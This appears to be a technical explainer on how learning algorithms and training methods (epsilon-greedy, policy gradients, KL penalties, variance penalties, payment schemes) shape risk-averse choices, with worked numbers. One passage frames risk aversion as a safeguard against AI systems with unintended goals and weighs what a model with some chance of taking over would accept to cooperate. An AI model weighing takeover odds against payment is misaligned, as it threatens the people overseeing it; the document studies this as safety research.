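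Navigation shows how the form of the policy can change the effect of caution on average return. The planner has to reach a goal on the far side of a zone where its movements become very noisy. Straight-line plans cannot correct their course. The risk-neutral one often misses the goal and has the lowest average return of the four planners, while the risk-averse one does better by going around the zone. The risk-neutral reactive policy goes through the zone, corrects its course on the way and has the highest average return. For a policy that can react, going around lowers the average return, so expected-return training would penalize the detour.

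Patton and colleagues also tested much milder risk aversion, with β = −0.001 in Navigation and the reservoirs and −0.0001 in the heating task. The averages were comparable to the risk-neutral ones in the first two tasks and higher in the third, while the variance fell by less than under strong risk aversion. They conclude that a suitable β can reduce variance without much loss in the average. The same is true in the investment example, where a slight reduction in x lowers the premium much more than it lowers J.

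If a developer continued training the cautious reservoir policy with exact expected-return gradients and small steps, J could not fall, so the policy could not drift to the riskier one that the risk-neutral planner found, which has a lower average. It could still lose some of its caution if a less cautious policy had a higher average than both. In the heating task, a developer who differentiated simulated returns would not have this guarantee, because the gradient would omit the penalty. Further training could cool the rooms toward the threshold, removing the caution and lowering the average return.

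## A learner that comes to prefer the steadier option

A sure $50 and a coin flip for $100 have the same average, so the exact expected-return gradient is zero and favors neither. But most learners have to estimate the averages from the payoffs of their own choices, and those choices depend on the estimates. This loop can lead a learner to take the sure $50 almost every time, even if it aims only for the highest average reward.

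### How an unlucky estimate lasts

*Epsilon-greedy* is one of the simplest rules for learning from repeated choices. The learner tracks the average payoff it has received from each option. In each round, it takes the option with the highest average with probability 1 − ε and picks an option at random with probability ε. With two options and ε = 0.1, it takes the leading option 95% of the time and the other 5%. It breaks ties at random.

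The table traces a possible run with the sure $50 and the coin flip. The learner first tries each option once. When the flip has the lower estimated value, the learner tries it once every 20 rounds on average, and in this run it does so exactly every 20 rounds.

| Round | Choice | Payoff | Estimate for the flip | Chance of flipping next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sure sum | $50 | none | first try |
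| 2 | flip | $100 | $100 | 95% |
| 3 | flip | $0 | $50 | 50% |
| 4 | flip | $0 | $33.33 | 5% |
| 5–23 | sure sum | $50 each | $33.33 | 5% |
| 24 | flip | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| 25 | flip | $0 | $40 | 5% |
| 26–44 | sure sum | $50 each | $40 | 5% |
| 45 | flip | $0 | $33.33 | 5% |

The learner's $100 estimate for the flip after round 2 was $50 too high, and the next round corrected it. The $33.33 estimate after round 4 was only about $17 too low, but it lasted 20 rounds. By round 45, the learner had taken the sure sum 39 times. Its estimate for the sure sum had been right since the first try, so only its estimate for the flip could stay wrong.

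### The theorem for equal averages

In *Risk preferences of learning algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, epsilon-greedy chooses the lower-variance option with probability approaching one when the averages are equal. Their preprint (2022) gives the conditions. The exploration rate ε must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring, and a rate of 1/t in round t is slow enough. One of the options with the highest average must pay a fixed amount, and the others must have continuous payoffs that are symmetric around their averages. The result also holds for a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is the coin flip on a different scale.

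The proof tracks the flip's total payoff minus $50 for each flip taken. The flip is ahead when this total is positive. Each flip raises or lowers the total by $50 with equal probability, but the total doesn't change when the learner takes the sure sum. The total therefore changes in almost every round while it is positive and soon crosses back below zero, where it changes rarely and can stay for a long time. For continuous symmetric payoffs, the chance that such a total stays positive for n tries in a row is about 1/√(πn), or 5.6% for 100 tries.

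The size of the effect is easy to calculate if ε stays fixed. After many rounds, the chance that the flip is in the lead approaches

√(ε/2) / (√(ε/2) + √(1 − ε/2)).

This chance is 50% if every choice is random, 19% at ε = 0.1 and 6.6% at ε = 0.01. Less exploration makes the learner more cautious, and the chance goes to zero as ε does.

Haupt and Narayanan call an algorithm risk-neutral only if it ends up choosing options with equal average rewards equally often. Epsilon-greedy is risk-averse by that standard, but preferring the steadier option doesn't reduce expected return when the averages are equal.

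Their simulations, with 100 runs each, suggest that the conditions can be relaxed. Epsilon-greedy also came to prefer a sure payoff over a gamble with a lopsided exponential distribution. The preference was weaker when no option had a fixed payoff. Among three options with payoffs spread evenly over ranges of 0.5, 1 and 2 around zero, the learner chose the narrowest range most often and the widest least often, but didn't settle on the narrowest.

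### When the riskier option is better

If the riskier option has a higher average reward, epsilon-greedy eventually learns to prefer it, because continued exploration makes its estimates accurate enough to identify the better option. This can take a long time. In a simulation in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), the learner chose between a sure 0, a sure −1 and a gamble spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which averages 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, it still chose the sure 0 more than half the time, forgoing at least 0.05 per round on average compared with always choosing the gamble.

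The exploration rate explains the delay. At a rate of 1/t, the learner makes about 7.5 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds, and about 2.5 of them, a third, are the gamble. If the gamble's estimated value is behind, the next 2.5 exploratory tries take until about round 1.8 million. The first draw from the gamble is negative 45% of the time, so many learners start with a low estimate and have few chances to correct it.

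### Two corrections

The first correction gives more weight to payoffs from choices the learner was unlikely to make. Reweighted epsilon-greedy divides each payoff by √π before averaging, where π is the probability with which the learner chose that option in that round. A flip taken at a 5% chance then counts for about 4.5 times its face value, and one taken at 95% counts for about 1.03 times. The running total now moves rarely but in large steps when the flip is behind, and often but in small steps when it is ahead. The variance per round is the same in both cases, so the total no longer lingers below zero.

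Dividing by π itself would give an unbiased estimate of the average, but it overcorrects. The next table shows the long-run chance that the flip is in the lead at a fixed ε of 0.1, with payoffs measured as gains or losses relative to the sure $50.

| Each payoff divided by | Chance that the flip leads |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary epsilon-greedy) | 19% |
| √π | 50% |
| π | 81% |

Haupt and Narayanan found the same reversal in a simulation, where the unbiased version preferred the gamble. An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in any given run, and the learner's choices depend on how long each error lasts.

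The proof for the √π version covers two options that both average zero, one of which always gives zero, and it requires exploration to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the preference for the safe option returned when exploration shrank as 1/t or when a third, worse option was available.

The second correction works for any number of options. Optimistic epsilon-greedy adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to each estimate, where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the learner has tried the option. With ρ = 2, an option tried 5 times in 1,000 rounds gets a bonus of 2.35, and one tried 995 times gets 0.17. The learner therefore returns to a neglected option even after bad luck. The proof requires a large enough ρ, and with ρ = 0.02 the simulated learner was cautious again.

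The 2026 paper applies the same theorems to recommendation systems. The options are products to highlight, and the payoff is a measurement of how well a product suits a user. Haupt and Narayanan argue that a platform could favor its own products, or those of established sellers, simply because it measures their fit more accurately. Competing products might suit users equally well and equally reliably, in which case the learner is avoiding noise in its feedback rather than risk to the user. The argument rests on the theorems and simulations, not on data from an actual platform.

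### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described the underlying mechanism in 2001 as the hot stove effect. A learner who avoids an option after bad outcomes gets no further information about it, so underestimates last longer than overestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this happens even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start.

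In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. In expectation, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 because ten new draws dilute it, while −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of estimates are negative. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large, at −0.705. An option that always pays the same amount produces no bias, which is why this kind of learning looks like risk aversion.

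The bias shrinks toward zero as the learner collects more data. When the averages differ, the bias eventually becomes too small to change the ranking, so the caution is temporary. But in an exact tie, even a tiny underestimate ranks the risky option lower, so the preference for the sure sum never disappears.

Some of the problem remains even with more careful statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief about the option's average payoff and adjusts it according to the amount of evidence. Denrell proves that such learners have no bias on average. But if payoffs and prior are normally distributed and better early results lead to more sampling, more than half of the learners still end up with an estimate below the prior average. The rest overestimate by larger amounts, which offsets the underestimates in the average.

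### Agents trained to learn

In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) found slight risk aversion in a neural network trained on a risk-neutral objective. The network had a memory and played many games of twenty rounds each. In each game, one option gave a fixed reward and the other gave a noisy reward with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The fixed reward and the average of the noisy one both changed from game to game, so the network had to learn within each game which option was better.

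Delétang and colleagues trained five agents with different values of a risk parameter β, which changes how heavily the learning rule weights results above and below expectation. At β = 0, the rule weights both equally and reduces to ordinary training. They then recorded each agent's choice in the twentieth round for a grid of payoff combinations, with 30 runs per combination. The β = 0 agent slightly favored the fixed payoff when both options had the same average payoff.

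They believe that the noisy exploration policy used in training caused this, but they did not test it. The hot stove effect within each game could also explain it, since an agent that abandons the noisy option after a few bad draws would still be avoiding it in round twenty. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Because they trained only one agent for each value of β, the result could also be specific to a single training run.

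### Noise in policy gradients

A basic policy-gradient learner keeps no estimate for each option, and its sampled updates are unbiased, as *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) confirms for softmax policies. But earlier luck affects which options the policy samples later.

A learner again chooses between the sure $50 and the coin flip, taking the flip with probability q. With a baseline of $50, taking the sure $50 changes nothing. Taking the flip raises or lowers the log-odds of choosing it again by 50η(1 − q), with equal probability. The average change is zero, and the variance per round is proportional to q(1 − q)². Jia and Ouyang (2026) analyze a continuous-time model of softmax training in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*. Their model behaves the same way when average rewards are equal, because only the noise remains.

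This variance is about 0.0098 at q = 1% and 0.0001 at q = 99%, in units of 2,500η², so the policy drifts about a hundred times more slowly when it almost always flips than when it almost never does. Epsilon-greedy stays at the safe end for a long time because it rarely samples the flip there. Rare sampling also slows this policy at the safe end, but tiny updates slow it even more at the risky end. With very small steps and extremely long runs, the chance that the flip is the more likely choice approaches two thirds. If the baseline is fixed at some other value, the sure sum also moves the parameters and the chance approaches one half. This kind of learner therefore does not share epsilon-greedy's preference for the steadier option.

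Bad luck can still make a policy-gradient learner commit to the sure sum when the coin flip has the higher average. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline affects this risk, even though it doesn't change the average update. If the baseline is below most payoffs, nearly every update makes the action just taken more likely, which they call committal behavior. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat that action.

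Suppose the policy starts with a 50% probability of choosing the sure $40, has a step size of 0.01, and happens to choose the $40 five times in a row. The probability of choosing it again rises to 69% if the baseline is $0, but falls to 43% if the baseline is $50.

Whether the policy commits permanently to the sure option depends on how fast the chance of a flip falls. With a baseline of $0, the ordinary rule reduces that chance to about 2.6% after 100 sure choices in a row. After that, the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sure choices in a row. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the policy eventually flips again. The natural policy gradient divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Its steps do not shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so the chance of a flip falls exponentially, the sum stays finite, and the policy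 may never flip again.

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. They ran the natural policy gradient with a baseline of −1 100 times at each of three step sizes. As the step size increased, the share of runs in which the policy settled on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. With exact averages, the natural gradient is equivalent to the mirror-descent rule, which removed caution fastest in the $40 task, but with samples, the same speed can make the policy settle on the worse option.

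This experiment involved no risk, and an early run of heads could just as easily make a policy commit to a gamble. Chung and colleagues also trained agents in a grid of four rooms, where nearer goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest was worth 1. With lower baselines, the agents' choices became predictable sooner, and with the lowest baseline they got stuck without reaching any goal.

Reducing the noise does not reliably solve the problem. With three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can fall below 0.7, so choosing the second option reinforces it. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient can then settle on a worse option, while a higher baseline, which makes the updates noisier, guarantees that it finds the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that when rewards are fixed, using the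 policy's expected return as the baseline can also ensure that the natural gradient finds the best option.

The ordinary softmax rule has stronger guarantees. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to a mean-optimal policy with probability one at any constant step size. Jia and Ouyang prove the same for their continuous-time model when one option is uniquely best. They also show that the total forgone return grows only logarithmically if the steps are small enough. With two options, this requires a step size below the difference in averages divided by the larger variance. If one round counts as one unit of time, the limit is 0.004 when the flip is compared with a sure $40 and 0.0004 when it is compared with a sure $49. The steps must be smaller when the flip is riskier or its lead is smaller. Above the limit, the policy still converges, but rare runs that stay on the worse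 option for a very long time could account for most of the average loss.

Near-ties are harder to resolve when there are many other options. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a case with two noisy options whose averages are almost equal and a larger number of much worse ones. As the policy's probability of choosing the worse options falls, the two leaders gain that probability unevenly. Unless the step size is at most on the order of the squared difference between the leaders' averages, the policy effectively picks one of the two at random and may keep the slightly worse one throughout a very long run. For a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that means a step size of at most around 0.0001. Because the two leaders are equally noisy, neither benefits from being steadier, and early luck decides between them.

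## Training with a penalty for leaving a cautious starting policy

A developer who has made a model cautious may want to train it further for other skills. If the new training includes choices like the one between $40 and the coin flip, and rewards dollars won, it will make the model less cautious. A KL penalty or stopping early can limit this change, but the reward will still favor the flip unless the developer changes what the training maximizes.

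### Where a KL penalty settles

With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximizes

J − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) calls the policy with the highest value of this objective the KL-regularized optimal policy. For a single choice it has a simple form. Let r(a) be the average reward of action a, and define

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z,

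where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

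The flip pays $10 more on average than the sure $40, so the optimal policy's odds of taking the $40 are the reference policy's odds times exp(−10/β). If the reference policy takes the $40 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1, and the optimal policy's odds are 19 × exp(−10/β) to 1.

| β | Share taking the $40 | Expected return | Time for unpenalized training to reach that share |
|---|---|---|---|
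| 100 | 94.5% | $40.55 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 92% | $40.80 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 87% | $41.25 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 72% | $42.80 | 2.1 |
| 3.4 | 50% | $45.00 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11% | $48.87 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.1% | $49.99 | 120 |

The last column uses the same one-parameter rule and time units as the earlier calculation for this task. The $40 remains the more likely choice only if β exceeds 10/ln 19, or about 3.4.

Because β is an amount of money, a fixed KL penalty protects caution least when the stakes are highest. At β = 10, a policy trained from a cautious reference still makes the safe choice 87% of the time when the flip's expected value is $10 higher. If every amount is ten times larger, the choice is between a sure $400 and a flip for $1,000, and the flip's expected value is $100 higher. The same penalty then leaves the safe share below one in a thousand. Yet the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the larger flip at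 only about $69, so it has much more reason to decline than it did at the smaller stakes.

The penalty also preserves the reference policy's tendencies when they aren't cautious. If the reference policy chooses a sure $55 over the coin flip only 5% of the time, training with β = 10 raises that share to just 8%, even though the flip pays less on average.

### Why the first step meets no resistance

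Let θ be the log-odds of taking the $40 and θ_ref the reference's log-odds. The slope of the penalized objective is

−p(1−p)·[10 + β(θ − θ_ref)].

At the reference, the second term in the brackets is zero, so the slope is −0.475 for every β, the same as without a penalty. The penalty opposes the expected-return gradient only after the policy has moved, and the two balance when θ has fallen by 10/β. This is more than zero for any finite β, so the policy always loses some caution.

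In language-model training, the penalty's gradient is also zero when the current policy matches the reference. *iGRPO* (2026) applies a penalty to each token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The gradient of this penalty is −(ρ − 1)∇log π, where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the current policy's, so ρ is 1 when the two policies match. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), training starts with the reference's own parameters, so the penalty does not affect the direction of the first step.

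The penalty preserves caution when the options have equal averages. With a sure $50 against the flip, the optimal policy is the reference policy, which chooses the sure $50 with 95% probability. If noise or training on other tasks shifted the policy, the KL penalty would pull it back, but expected return alone would not.

These results assume that the reference stays fixed. If the developer trains in rounds with β = 10 and makes each round's result the reference for the next, the safe share falls from 95% to 87%, then 72%, then 49%, and reaches 11% after five rounds. Each round lowers the log-odds by another 10/β, so the penalty limits the speed of the change but not its total size.

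### When the formula uses single outcomes

The optimum depends on the average reward of each action. Some methods instead reweight sampled runs by the exponential of each run's own return, which produces a preference for risk. At β = 10, the average of exp(G/β) for the flip is about 11,014, the same as for a sure $93. Training from the cautious reference would then produce a policy that takes the $40 only 9% of the time instead of 87%.

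*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) shows that, for normally distributed returns, this raises the value of an option by half the variance of its returns, with returns measured in units of β. Nass and colleagues found the same tendency to favor high-variance options in relative entropy policy search, a method that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Its update is risk-seeking because it has the same form as the optimum above, with sampled returns in the exponent.

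De Vries and colleagues tested several rules on a choice between an option that averages 10 and a much noisier one that averages zero. The rule that exponentiates sampled returns settled on the noisy option fastest. GRPO, the group-based method introduced with the pass-or-fail tasks, found the better option as long as they reduced its step size when the noise grew. They classify GRPO as risk-neutral because its only change to the returns is to subtract the group's average.

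### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being unpredictable by adding τ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), to the objective. With two options, this entropy equals ln 2 minus the KL divergence from a policy that picks each option half the time, so the bonus acts like a KL penalty with that policy as the reference. The odds of taking the $40 become exp(−10/τ). The safe share is therefore 27% at τ = 10 and 47.5% at τ = 100, and it stays below one half for every τ.

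The bonus makes a cautious starting policy lose its caution faster. At 95%, the policy is more predictable than a random choice, so the bonus and the expected return both push it away from caution. With τ = 10, the combined push is almost four times as strong as that from expected return alone.

The result can differ if the bonus applies to complete written answers. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to phrase taking the $40 and only one to phrase taking the flip. A policy with maximum entropy would then take the $40 in 75% of its answers. At τ = 10, the optimal safe share is 52%, with the extra caution coming only from the number of phrasings.

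### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before the caution is gone. Without a penalty, 1.4 units of training lower the policy's share of cautious choices from 95% to 87%, the same share that a KL penalty with β = 10 produces. The penalized policy has reached a balance at 87%, while the unpenalized one would keep becoming less cautious if training resumed. Its slope at 87% is −1.09, more than twice the slope at the start, because the policy now tries the flip more often.

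The policy's share of safe choices falls below one half at 2.5 units of training and reaches 11% at 3.7. If the other skills take 4 units to learn, stopping early enough to preserve the caution would leave those skills only partly learned. Early stopping works better when the safe choice gives up little expected return. If the sure sum were $49 instead of $40, the policy would still take it almost 95% of the time after 1.4 units.

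### Subtracting the risk premium

If the developer subtracts the risk premium from the average return, the objective becomes the certainty equivalent. The gradient is zero for a policy that already maximizes this objective at an interior point, so further training does not push the policy to become more or less cautious.

In the investment example from the discussion of shallow maxima, the average return was highest at x = 10 and the cautious agent chose 9.09. If training subtracts the premium, the objective peaks at 9.09. Now suppose instead that a policy picks x with a small, fixed amount of random noise, starts at 9.09 and trains with a KL penalty. The penalty grows with the squared distance from 9.09. If it rises away from 9.09 as steeply as the average return falls away from 10, the policy settles halfway between 9.09 and 10, at 9.55.

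In the choice between $40 and the flip, subtracting the premium reverses the pressure, and training moves the policy from 95% toward 100%.

The premium is hard to measure directly, so a common substitute is a variance penalty, which maximizes E[G] − λVar[G]. For small gambles, the CARA premium is about α/2 times the variance, so λ = α/2 gives nearly the same objective. With λ = 0.005, the flip scores 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, less than the $40. With λ = 0.002, the flip still leads by $5, half its original lead, so some of the pressure toward it remains. The order reverses only when λ exceeds about 0.004.

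The approximation can fail badly for large gambles. The 75% chance of $600 has an average of $450 and a variance of 67,500, so with λ = 0.01 it scores −225, which is worse than a sure $0. No agent that prefers more money to less would turn down a gamble that cannot lose money. The corresponding CARA agent, with α = 0.02, values this gamble at about $69.

### How a variance penalty changes the updates

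The gradient of the variance has a score-function form like that of J. A variance penalty replaces each return G in the update with

G − λ(G − J)²,

which lowers the weight of runs far from the average in either direction. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, identify two practical difficulties. The formula contains the average return multiplied by its own gradient, so an unbiased estimate needs independent sets of runs for the two factors. The squared returns also make the updates unstable when returns are large. Scaling down the rewards doesn't simply fix this, because a factor of c changes the mean by c and the variance by c², which alters the trade-off between them.

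Luo and colleagues compared penalties on nine measures of spread. In a maze, the shortest route passed through a cell with a random reward, and a longer route avoided that cell for a slightly lower average return. Training with a penalty on the variance, or on only the part of it below the mean, was too unstable for agents to learn the safe route reliably. Agents trained with the other seven measures learned it, though some did so less reliably under certain reward distributions.

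Another experiment used a moon-landing game modified so that landing on the right-hand side added random points averaging zero. This noise did not give either side a higher expected return. With four of the measures, including the Gini deviation (half the average absolute difference between two independent returns), the agent learned to land on the left more than 80% of the time. The standard deviation, although closely related to the variance, did not produce a clearly cautious policy here.

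### The entropic-risk gradient

Nass and colleagues' method avoids the variance approximation by following the gradient of the certainty equivalent itself. With α as the caution setting, and after adding a constant that averages out, it replaces each return in the update with

(1/α)·[1 − exp(−α(G − CE))],

where CE is the certainty equivalent of the current policy's return. The next table gives these weights for a policy that almost always takes the $40, with α = 0.01. Its certainty equivalent is about $40, so the ordinary rule uses a baseline of $40 for comparison.

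| Outcome | Ordinary weight | Entropic weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $40 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip, heads | +60 | +45.1 |
| Flip, tails | −40 | −49.2 |
| Average for the flip | +10 | −2.0 |

The exponential gives the win less weight and the loss more, so trying the flip makes the policy less likely, on average, to try it again. Nass and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the rule becomes the ordinary policy gradient with the average return as its baseline.

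The developer can also transform the reward with the exponential and then use standard training algorithms. But the exponentials of large losses quickly become too large to handle. At α = 0.01, the exponential of a loss of about $8,900 exceeds the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained a network to predict exponentiated returns in a pole-balancing task, using two cautious and two risk-seeking settings. It learned an optimal policy with only one of these settings. When they made the network predict the logarithm instead, and rescaled and capped its gradients, it learned an optimal policy with all four. They caution that the exponential may still cause instability in other tasks, and that the developer has to tune the risk setting for each task.

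### A measured trade-off

In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) measured how much performance is lost to caution in a simulated underwater task. A robot picks up data at collection points and delivers it at transmission points, and each move has a higher cost when the robot carries more data. They used Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. To make the learner cautious, they sampled two possible next states at each step and used the worse one to update its estimates. In expectation, this update uses the average future cost plus its Gini deviation.

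The policies were tested on 300 new environments. The measure of spread is the upper semideviation, which is the average amount by which the loss exceeds its mean, counting losses below the mean as zero.

| Chance of destroying the robot | Mean reward, risk-neutral | Mean reward, cautious | Spread, risk-neutral | Spread, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229.29 | 219.99 | 742.44 | 719.13 |
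| 5% | 127.18 | 129.41 | 211.12 | 186.22 |
| 10% | 38.03 | 51.65 | 122.26 | 111.70 |

Without destruction, caution lowered the mean reward by about 4% and the spread by about 3%. A developer would accept that trade only if a point of spread mattered at least 0.4 times as much as a point of mean reward. When the test included destruction, which neither learner had trained with, the cautious policy had a higher mean and a smaller spread. Patel and Ruszczyński explain the result by noting that this kind of caution is mathematically equivalent to planning for the worst of a set of slightly different environments, and that set happened to cover the altered tests.

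The differences in the mean are small compared with the noise. A semideviation of 742 implies a standard deviation of at least 1,480, so the standard error of the mean over 300 environments would be at least 85. The policies ran in the same environments, which may make the comparison more precise, but Patel and Ruszczyński do not report an error for the difference.

### KL penalties in current language-model training

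KL penalties remain in use in 2026. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward in training from human feedback as a learned preference score combined with a KL penalty to a reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the penalty key to stabilizing updates and preserving general abilities. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, uses one to prevent damaged language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward. None of these purposes concerns risk attitudes, so a β tuned for them may not preserve caution.

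The strength of the penalty varies. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in small experiments that train models from scratch and 0.001 for a language model learning grade-school mathematics. In the small experiments, removing the penalty made GRPO's errors increase during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. But that penalty compares the policy with the one that produced the latest data, so, like the moving reference above, it does not tie the model to its starting point. These works show that researchers still use KL penalties, but not how common the penalties are among the largest developers.

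Penalties of this size would only weakly preserve the starting policy's caution. Suppose $100 counts as one point of reward and the reference is fixed, so that the flip's expected reward is 0.1 points higher than the safe option's. The safe share would fall from 95% to 61% at β = 0.04, and almost to zero at β = 0.001. If GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of a large group, the safe share at β = 0.04 would be only about 9%. Actual training may produce different shares because, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out, the usual penalty on each token leaves out that token's effect on the divergence later in the answer.

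Small groups considerably slow the loss of caution. When GRPO samples eight answers from the 95% policy, 66% of groups contain no flip and produce no reward-driven update. Another 28% contain exactly one. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that flip gets a weight of +2.65 if it lands heads and −2.65 if it lands tails, so these groups cancel out on average and the flip's higher average payoff has no effect. Only the remaining 6% push the policy toward the flip. At the start of training, the average push is about a twentieth of what it would be with very large groups.

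## Paying a model so that higher return means risk-averse choices

A developer could keep the rewards and the training objective the same and change how many dollars the model receives for each reward. Thornley and MacAskill describe this payment scheme in their June 2026 report for Forethought. By contrast, a KL penalty slows the loss of caution about money, and subtracting the risk premium changes what training maximizes.

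Risk aversion is meant as a safeguard in case AI systems turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate. With the same chance, a CARA system with α = 0.01 would cooperate for a 51% chance of about $394, which a developer could easily afford.

### Lotteries and the rest of training

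One way to teach this caution is what Thornley and MacAskill call Resource Lottery Training. The developer offers the model real gambles, such as a choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and trains it to pick the option with the highest expected utility under the target function. The developer then runs the chosen lottery and lets the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. During training, the developer varies the prizes, the probabilities, the number of options and the model's existing wealth.

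The stakes determine what a model can learn from such a choice. At α = 0.01, the $10 gamble has a certainty equivalent of $4.88, so the target agent takes it over the sure $4, as a risk-neutral agent would. The two agents choose differently only when the sure sum is between $4.88 and $5, a range of 12 cents. For the $100 coin flip, the range is about $12.

Thornley and MacAskill see two drawbacks. Lotteries can make up only a fraction of training, and the capability training that makes up the rest could reward conflicting risk attitudes. This could undo the lottery training or make the model behave unpredictably.

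The other drawback is that the developer needs to know what probabilities the model assigns to the outcomes. Lotteries with stated odds meet this requirement, but a model that is cautious with stated odds may not be cautious when the odds are unclear, as they would be in a rebellion.

### The payment rule

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL) is a proposed solution to both problems. The developer pays the model during ordinary capability training and shows it each payment. The developer ties the payments to the rewards so that a higher expected return always means a higher expected utility over money.

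Let r_t be the reward at step t and γ the discount factor used in training. Let P_t be the payment at step t and δ the discount factor that the developer wants the model to apply to later payments. The model's wealth, including discounted payments so far, is then

A_t = A_{t−1} + δ^{t−1} P_t.

The developer chooses each payment so that the increase in utility is proportional to the discounted reward, with a positive scale k:

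u(A_t) − u(A_{t−1}) = k γ^{t−1} r_t.

Adding up these equations over a run of T steps cancels every utility except the first and the last. The rewards on the right add up to k times the return G, so

u(A_T) − u(A_0) = kG.

If the starting wealth A_0 is fixed, averaging over runs and taking the gradient gives

E[u(A_T)] = kJ + u(A_0), and so ∇E[u(A_T)] = k∇J.

Expected utility and expected return therefore rank all policies in the same order, and their gradients point in the same direction. This was also true of pass-or-fail tasks because they had only two possible returns, but here it holds for any number of returns because the rewards match the utility function.

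For CARA utility, the increase in utility from a payment is exp(−αA_{t−1}) · [1 − exp(−αδ^{t−1}P_t)]. Setting this equal to kγ^{t−1}r_t and solving for the payment gives the rule:

P_t = −(1/(αδ^{t−1})) · ln[1 − kγ^{t−1} r_t exp(αA_{t−1})].

To apply this rule, the developer needs to know only the rewards the model received, not any probabilities. The averages in J use the environment's actual probabilities, so a model that misjudges them also loses return.

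Each payment depends on what the model has already earned. With α = 0.01, k = 0.5, no starting wealth and no discounting, a reward of 0.5 pays $28.8 on the first step. A second reward of 0.5 pays $40.5, because each extra dollar now adds less to the model's utility. The total is $69.3, the same as for a single reward of 1.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that when two reward functions depend only on the current step, the return from one can be a transformation of the return from the other only if the transformation is a straight line. No such function can therefore express exponential utility over an existing return. The total payment under PARL is also a curved function of the return, so payments based only on the current step could not produce it, and the rule has to keep track of wealth.

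### One choice in numbers

In a one-step task with the same settings, the payment for a reward r is −100 ln(1 − 0.5r) dollars.

| Reward | Payment | Utility of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $28.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | $32.2 | 0.275 |
| 1 | $69.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the model can choose between a certain reward of 0.55 and an even chance of 0 or 1. The gamble pays $34.7 on average and the certain reward pays $32.2, so a model that maximizes average dollars takes the gamble and gets an expected return of 0.5 instead of 0.55. The CARA model values the gamble at only $28.8, so it takes the certain reward, which has the higher expected return. The expected-return gradient therefore penalizes risk neutrality over money, not the cautious choice.

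The coin flip for $100 shows the same reversal. Under the payment rule, a sure $40 gives a reward of 0.659, while the flip gives either 1.264 or 0, which averages 0.632. When reward equaled dollars, the flip had the higher average reward. Now the sure $40 is higher by 0.027, so training favors it.

Training also penalizes a model that is too cautious. The next table lists the lowest sure reward that models with different attitudes to money would accept instead of the earlier gamble between rewards of 0 and 1.

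| Model's α over dollars | Takes the sure reward above | Largest forgone return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.586 | 0.086 |
| 0.005 | 0.543 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 (target) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.419 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | 0.248 | 0.252 |

For example, the model with α = 0.02 takes a sure reward of 0.45 over a gamble that averages 0.5. Only a model with the target attitude gives up no expected reward, whatever the size of the sure reward.

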